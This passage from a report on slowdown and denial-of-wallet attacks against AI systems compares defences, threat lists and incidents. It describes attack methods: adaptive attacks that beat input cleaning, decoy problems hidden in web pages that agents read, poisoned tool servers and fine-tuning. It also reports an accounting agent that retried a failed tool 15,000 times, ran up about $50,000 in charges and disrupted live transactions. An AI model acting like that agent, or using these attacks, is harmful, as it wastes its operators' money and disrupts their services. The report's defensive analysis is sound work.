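The GateDrain study, which looked at devices that send images they are uncertain about to the cloud, gives good reason to doubt that cleaning inputs is a reliable defence. Gu and colleagues tested twelve cleaning settings, including JPEG compression at three quality levels, added noise, blurring filters and random resizing. Against the original attack, the best setting reduced the share of images sent to the cloud from 99.9% to 85.6%. The researchers then adapted the attack to each setting, and the share rose to at least 99.8% in every case.

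Rounding normally stops an attacker from computing a useful gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the rounded result. The researchers avoided this by rounding when they ran the network but ignoring the rounding when they computed the gradient. For random changes such as noise, they averaged the gradient over eight random versions at each step.

At its strongest settings, cleaning also lowered the device's accuracy on normal images by up to 6.1 percentage points and increased the share of them sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, adding to the traffic the defence was meant to reduce.

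The study shows that success against an attack not adapted to a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. It doesn't prove that DefQ fails, because DefQ was not among the twelve settings and GateDrain attacks a different kind of decision. The same caution applies to the cleaning methods in EVADE and to Schoof and colleagues' method of randomly changing the height of each picture, which cut NMS time on an attacked YOLOv5 model by up to 90%.

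### Retraining the model

The survey describes a form of adversarial training for object detectors that accounts for the hardware. It uses the detector's score for whether a box contains any object as a stand-in for running time, and focuses particularly on the background, where phantom boxes tend to appear. On a Jetson Orin NX under attack, the training raised the frame rate from 13 to 43 frames per second, fast enough for ordinary video. There is still a trade-off between normal accuracy and robustness, though the survey describes the balance as better than before.

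Another method retrains BERT models that have early exits. Generating attacked sentences for training is slow, so the developers instead used sentences in which they had randomly swapped about 20% of the words or replaced them with synonyms. Before the retraining, an attack called SlowBERT pushed the average exit to layer 11.49. Afterwards, the model exited at layer 6.1 to 6.4 under attack, about as early as it normally did. But it lost 8 to 18 percentage points of accuracy on normal text. For many applications, a smaller model without early exits might be a better choice.

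Adversarial training was less successful against WAFFLE and DeepSloth, so success against SlowBERT says little about other attacks.

### Looking for signs of an attack

Output length is the simplest warning sign of an attack on a language model, and monitoring it would quickly expose a tampered model that never stops. It is less informative for single requests because some legitimate questions need long answers.

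Software can detect a looping model by checking for repetition while the model writes. This check doesn't catch attacks such as Chatter Attack, which avoid word-for-word repetition.

Monitoring energy use and activation density could reveal sponge inputs, but a strict threshold would also flag the ordinary photographs that Müller and Quiring found to produce unusually dense activations.

Filters differ in which attacks they miss. When Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on Llama-8B, normal prompts scored about 15 and optimised strings about 5,100, so a filter could easily separate them. AutoDoS prompts scored only 3.4, so a filter for strange text would let them through. The researchers also used a language model to check prompts, and it caught AutoDoS but missed the poisoned-model attack. When it checked outputs instead, it caught the poisoned-model attack but missed AutoDoS in at least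 half of cases. ReasoningBomb's puzzles almost always got past similar filters.

Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is hostile, and a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. It then flags about ten normal requests for each hostile one. An operator could use such a detector to give flagged requests lower priority, but rejecting them would mostly harm legitimate customers.

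### Quotas, fair queues and isolation

Server rules can limit how much one customer's requests affect another's. Continuous batching already provides some isolation, but Wang and colleagues showed that it ends when the server runs out of memory. Limiting the memory each customer may hold would help. If the KV cache has room for 180,000 tokens and each customer may use 18,000, no customer can fill more than a tenth of it.

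A fair queue gives customers equal shares of the server instead of serving requests in order of arrival. VTC, a scheduler for language-model servers, counts the tokens it has processed for each customer and gives priority to those with the lowest counts. Another system estimates the length of each request and sends long and short ones to different groups of machines. It is meant to save money, but it probably also keeps long hostile requests away from many ordinary users.

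All rules based on accounts have the weakness that an attacker can open more accounts. The GateDrain study examines this in detail. In its simulation, each account could send 5 requests to the cloud at once and then 0.69 per second, so n accounts could send at most

n × (5 + 0.69 × seconds)

One account can send about 46 requests in a minute, and 100 accounts can send 4,640, but the cloud server can process only about 2,190. A shared cap on requests from all customers who haven't proved their identity prevents this overload. The researchers set the cap to 20 requests at once and 14.95 per second, which allows about 917 in the first minute no matter how many accounts the attacker has.

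The table shows what happened when an attacker spread the requests over many accounts. Delays are 99th percentiles for normal requests that the cloud accepted.

| Rules | Delay, verified customers | Delay, all normal customers | Unverified normal requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Quota for each account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for verified customers | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
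| Quotas, reserved places and priority | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| The same with a global cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Quotas for each account had almost no effect. Giving verified customers priority protected them but made unverified customers wait much longer. Only the global cap shortened the delay for both groups, but it refused about half of the legitimate requests from unverified customers. When a request was refused, the customer received the answer that their own device had already computed. The researchers estimate that this lowered accuracy across all normal requests from 89.7% to 85.5%.

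A looser cap of 32 requests per second refused only about 3% of unverified normal requests but raised the delay for all normal customers to about 1.5 seconds, so the operator has to choose between refusing more requests and making customers wait longer.

Gu and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the rules. The attackers used up to 2,500 accounts, kept each one near its quota or sent requests in bursts. The 99th percentile delay for verified customers stayed below 90 milliseconds throughout. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attackers had no stolen credentials.

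### The defences compared

An enforced limit works against an adaptive attacker by design, unless the attacker can bypass the software that enforces it. Only a test against such an attacker can show whether the other defences work.

| Defence | What it bounds | Tested against an adaptive attacker | Cost to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on boxes after NMS | Boxes per frame that reach the tracker | No | Drops real objects in crowded scenes |
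| TrackShield | Comparisons inside the tracker | No | About 1 ms per frame and 1 point of accuracy |
| Enforced output limit | Tokens in one reply | Holds by design | Cuts off long answers |
| Task-wide budget | Total cost of an agent's task | Holds by design | Stops some legitimate long tasks |
| PD3F | No firm maximum; shortens outputs of heavy users | No | 40% lower throughput on one of six models |
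| Conformal Thinking | Rate of errors from stopping early | No | Errors up to the rate the operator accepts |
| CoT-Valve | Nothing; shortens typical reasoning | No | Less than 0.2% of accuracy |
| Request to be brief | Nothing; shortens typical reasoning | No | Little outside mathematics |
| Input cleaning | Nothing; tries to remove the attack | DefQ no; twelve other settings yes, and all failed | Up to 6.1 points of accuracy in the twelve settings |
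| Adversarial training for detectors | Nothing; reduces phantom boxes | No | A trade-off with normal accuracy |
| Retrained multi-exit BERT | Nothing; restores early exits | No | 8 to 18 points of accuracy |
| Quotas and priority with a global cap | Requests admitted from unverified customers | Yes, for changes in traffic; delays stayed low | Refuses 52.1% of unverified normal requests |

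## Where slowdown attacks stand among threats to deployed AI

Security teams can't defend against everything at once, so they often start from published lists of threats. The main lists include slowdown attacks, but under different names and alongside different threats.

### Three threat lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks on machine learning by whether they violate integrity, availability or confidentiality. Gu and colleagues adopt this scheme in their survey and place slowdown attacks under availability.

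ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, has separate entries for "Denial of ML Service" and "Cost Harvesting". The same attack can fall under either, depending on how the victim gets its computing. If a hostile prompt adds 10,000 tokens to an answer, a company with its own GPUs loses some capacity, while a company that buys tokens from a provider gets a larger bill.

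OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models and calls the relevant one unbounded consumption. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that OWASP created this category for the 2025 list by widening an earlier one on denial of service. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, a Japanese translation of the 2025 entry, links to both of MITRE's techniques.

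Unbounded consumption covers much more than slowdown attacks. An SC Media article on the 2025 entry includes attackers who copy a model by sending it carefully chosen queries. Copying a model breaches confidentiality, and each query can take little compute to answer.

The "10" in the entry's label is its place on the 2025 list. OWASP released a new list in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists unbounded consumption sixth, after prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (agents with more power than they need), supply-chain risks, and data and model poisoning.

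The rise from tenth to sixth is weak evidence that slowdown attacks have become more common. Other threats in the same category could have caused it. OWASP (2026) also changed its method for the new list, testing its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. A high rank also doesn't mean that a risk often leads to incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection ranked first for the third time although relatively few incidents are on record.

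OWASP's categories also overlap, because some describe how an attacker gets in and others describe the harm. Going by their names, several slowdown attacks fit two categories.

| Attack | How it reaches the model | Other category on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| OverThink | Decoy problems in a web page or file | Prompt injection (1st) |
| Beyond Max Tokens | Altered messages from a tool server | Supply chain (4th) |
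| Gao and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning | Very long training examples | Data and model poisoning (5th) |
| ReasoningBomb | A puzzle that a customer types in | None |

Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Slowdown attacks can use it to reach a model. If developers found a way to make models ignore every instruction and puzzle in the web pages they read, OverThink would probably stop working. ReasoningBomb would still work equally well, because its prompt is the customer's own question, which the model is supposed to answer.

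The overlap also makes incidents hard to count. A company that finds a decoy in a web page may well record it as prompt injection, even if the only damage was a large bill.

### The October 2026 guidance on tokens

In October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists it as ITSM.00.125. According to the summary in *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026), the agencies want organisations to monitor token use, set alerts for unusual activity, and reduce waste through caching, reusable templates and better prompts. They also want organisations to prepare for running out of tokens, whether through ordinary use or "denial-of-tokens" and "denial-of-wallet" attacks.

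A denial-of-wallet attack harms its victim by running up a usage-based bill. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *AI代理人引發安全擔憂 國際網路安全局發布Token消耗指南*, reports that cybersecurity agencies describe attackers who send complex or looping queries until an organisation's quota or budget runs out and legitimate services stop. *AI System Alerting and Denial of Wallet (DoW) / Spend Monitoring*, part of a framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also lists suspended service as a possible result.

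A spending limit can turn a financial attack into an outage, which may be worse. Suppose a company has an allowance of 100 million tokens a month at \$10 per million, and an attack makes each agent task use 80,000 tokens. The allowance runs out after 1,250 tasks, and every tool that draws on it stops working until the next month unless somebody raises the limit. Without a limit, the company would have paid \$1,000 for those tasks and its tools would have kept working.

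The agencies' answer is to rank uses by importance. According to 吳, the guidance has three tiers:

1. Cyber defence and incident response come first.
2. Core business work, such as compliance and policy analysis, comes next.
3. Everyday tasks, such as writing emails, come last, and the organisation can throttle them when demand is high.

If the company reserves 40 million tokens for the top tier and 30 million for the middle one, an attack on its email assistant can use up at most the remaining 30 million, so incident response continues as normal.

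Tiers help less when the attack arrives through the top tier, which is quite plausible because security tools have to read suspicious emails, malicious programs and log entries, all of which attackers can write. A decoy problem hidden in such a file would use up the tokens that the organisation most wants to protect. At 80,000 tokens per file, 500 files would exhaust the reserve of 40 million. A limit of 20,000 tokens per file would raise that number to 2,000 files. The operator therefore needs a budget for each task as well as for each tier.

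The agencies also advise operators of critical infrastructure to identify which essential functions depend on AI services, and to plan for working with less AI during outages, incidents and periods of high demand. A good fallback shouldn't depend on whatever failed. If an account's usage allowance runs out, for example, a second product on the same account would stop too, but a smaller model on the organisation's own servers would still run.

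This planning is useful even without an attacker. *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, July 2026) reported that the Army had brought back token limits because troops were using up their allowances faster than expected. An allowance that runs out early is therefore poor evidence of an attack.

### A \$50,000 accident

One of the most expensive failures of this kind also had no attacker. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an AI agent that reconciled accounts for a financial-services company whose name isn't public. When the agent came across a record with a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem, and in less than an hour it made over 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about \$50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. Churchill draws on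 Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

The figures come to about \$3.33 per call and more than four calls per second. At Fable 5's price of \$50 per million generated tokens, \$3.33 buys about 67,000 tokens, which would take 22 minutes to generate at 50 tokens per second. A single model generating one answer at a time couldn't have run up these charges. Either many calls ran in parallel, or most of the charges were for long inputs or other paid services. Limiting the length of each reply might therefore have done little to reduce the total.

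Churchill argues that companies often mistake seeing their costs for controlling them. The agent was spending \$50,000 an hour, so even if an alert had gone out at once and somebody had stopped the agent 15 minutes later, the company would have lost about \$12,500. Churchill recommends checking the budget before every paid call. A \$500 budget would then have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds.

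Churchill also advises that an agent should stop and ask a person when a tool fails, instead of retrying, and should have no more access than its job requires. This agent could write directly to the billing databases. A spending limit alone would have reduced the bill, but the agent might still have disrupted some transactions in its first 36 seconds.

### Stolen keys

Criminals run up other people's AI bills, and stealing an API key, the secret code that identifies a program to a paid service, is a simpler way to do it than a slowdown attack. Thoughtworks' *The token bleed* describes a campaign that the security company Aikido discovered, in which malicious add-ons for JetBrains programming tools stole developers' keys for OpenAI, DeepSeek and SiliconFlow. The thieves sell access to the stolen accounts. Researchers estimate that one such campaign can cost an account owner about \$100,000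 a day.

Thoughtworks calls the use of a stolen API key a denial-of-wallet attack. The victim's loss comes from the number of requests, each of which takes a normal amount of computation, so this isn't a slowdown attack. The defences also differ. A budget inside the victim's own application doesn't help, because the thief never goes through the application. The victim needs to replace the key, or to have already set a spending limit with the provider.

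Stealing keys also pays better than a slowdown attack. At the highest prices considered earlier, an attack through a malicious tool server added about \$40 to the cost of an agent's task. To cause a loss of \$100,000 a day, the attacker would have to affect 2,500 tasks a day, and would earn nothing from them. A slowdown attack suits somebody, such as a saboteur, an extortionist or a competitor, who wants to hurt a particular victim.

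Neither the accounting agent nor the stolen keys is evidence that criminals use slowdown attacks. Researchers have shown that some live services are vulnerable, including Microsoft's translator in 2020, but they were testing the services, not trying to harm anyone.

Real attacks might also be hard to recognise, since an invoice doesn't show whether a model spent 10,000 tokens on a difficult question or on a decoy. A low number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

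### Timing leaks

An attacker can also exploit variable running times without increasing them. If a system takes longer on some inputs than on others, anyone who can time it learns something about what it is processing. Gu and colleagues treat this as a separate threat because it reveals information and does not have to make the system do extra work.

Non-maximum suppression is an example, since its running time depends on the number of candidate boxes. Doubling the boxes from 100 to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. At the 0.16 nanoseconds per pair implied by Groundswell's timings, this adds about 2.4 microseconds. If network delay typically varies by a millisecond, an attacker would have to average about 170,000 measurements to reduce the uncertainty to the size of this difference. A program on the same machine could measure the time much more precisely.

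Early-exit networks probably leak more information through their timing. An image that leaves at the first of several exits may take a quarter as long as one that goes through the whole network, so the delay roughly indicates how confident the network was.

Capping the number of boxes doesn't stop the timing leak, because the running time of non-maximum suppression (NMS) still varies below the cap. A version of NMS that takes the same time for every input would stop it.

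### Robots that freeze

An attack can also make a system unavailable without causing any extra computation. Suppose a robot's model chooses a movement for each camera image, and an attacker alters the scene so that the model always chooses to stay still. Each decision takes the usual time and energy, but the robot never moves. Gu and colleagues call this denial of action and distinguish it from slowdown attacks.

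Limits on computation don't help here, and a running-time monitor would detect nothing unusual, so the operator has to check whether the robot is making progress on its task. The poisoned computer-using agents that learned to pause for nearly 28 hours are a similar case.

A slowdown attack can also stop a robot that is designed to halt whenever its perception falls behind. An observer couldn't tell from watching the robot whether a slowdown attack had caused the stop, but could tell from the timing records.

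### The dispute over priority

One argument for giving slowdown attacks high priority is safety. Gu and colleagues point out that a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may in effect have missed the pedestrian. Another is cost. When a service charges by the token, whoever writes the input partly determines the bill, and Tenable notes that an attacker can raise it simply by asking for an answer of a minimum length. Agents increase the risk because they read text from strangers and often run unsupervised. SC Media's article on the 2025 entry quotes a report that concludes the threat already exists.

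Sceptics can reply that most systems already have output limits and timeouts, which cap the damage from a single request. Long outputs barely delay other users while a server has memory to spare. Many of the attacks also work poorly on unfamiliar models. EVADE, for example, found that attacks designed for one version of YOLO failed on others.

Attackers who send prompts from their own metered accounts also have to pay for the tokens. GPT-5 produced an average of 6,783 tokens in response to each ReasoningBomb puzzle, which costs about 7 cents at \$10 per million tokens. The provider may even make a profit if it has spare capacity. On a flat-rate subscription of, say, \$20 a month, about 295 puzzles would use \$20 worth of tokens at list prices. But a heavy ordinary user could do the same, so a provider that offers such subscriptions needs a usage limit anyway.

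This objection holds for typed prompts but is weak for decoys in web pages, because other people's models read the decoys and those people pay for it. Limits on single replies also do little to protect agents.

For cars, the possible harm is much greater, but so are the obstacles. Most attacks on perception need the detector's weights and have worked only on digitally altered pictures. Somebody who can aim a projector at a road could also dazzle the camera, which requires no knowledge of the software. CP-FREEZER avoids these obstacles, but few cars on the road are exposed to it. A slowdown attack is therefore probably not the easiest way to make today's cars crash. Manufacturers still have good reason to measure their software's worst-case running time, because a crowded street can also produce an unusual number of boxes.

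For companies that run agents, the decision doesn't depend much on how many attackers there are. A budget limit is worth having if

chance of a runaway task per year > yearly cost of the limit / loss it would prevent

Suppose a limit costs a company \$1,000 a year by stopping some legitimate tasks too early, and would prevent a loss like the accounting agent's \$50,000. The limit pays for itself if the chance of such a loss, from accidents or attacks, is above 2% a year. Accidents alone could justify it for a company with many agents.

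Sixth place therefore seems reasonable for unbounded consumption as a whole, which includes every way a bill can grow too large. Slowdown attacks on their own probably belong lower for a chatbot with a firm output limit, where stolen keys and leaked data are more likely to cause serious losses. They belong higher for an unattended agent that reads outside text and can spend money without a limit.
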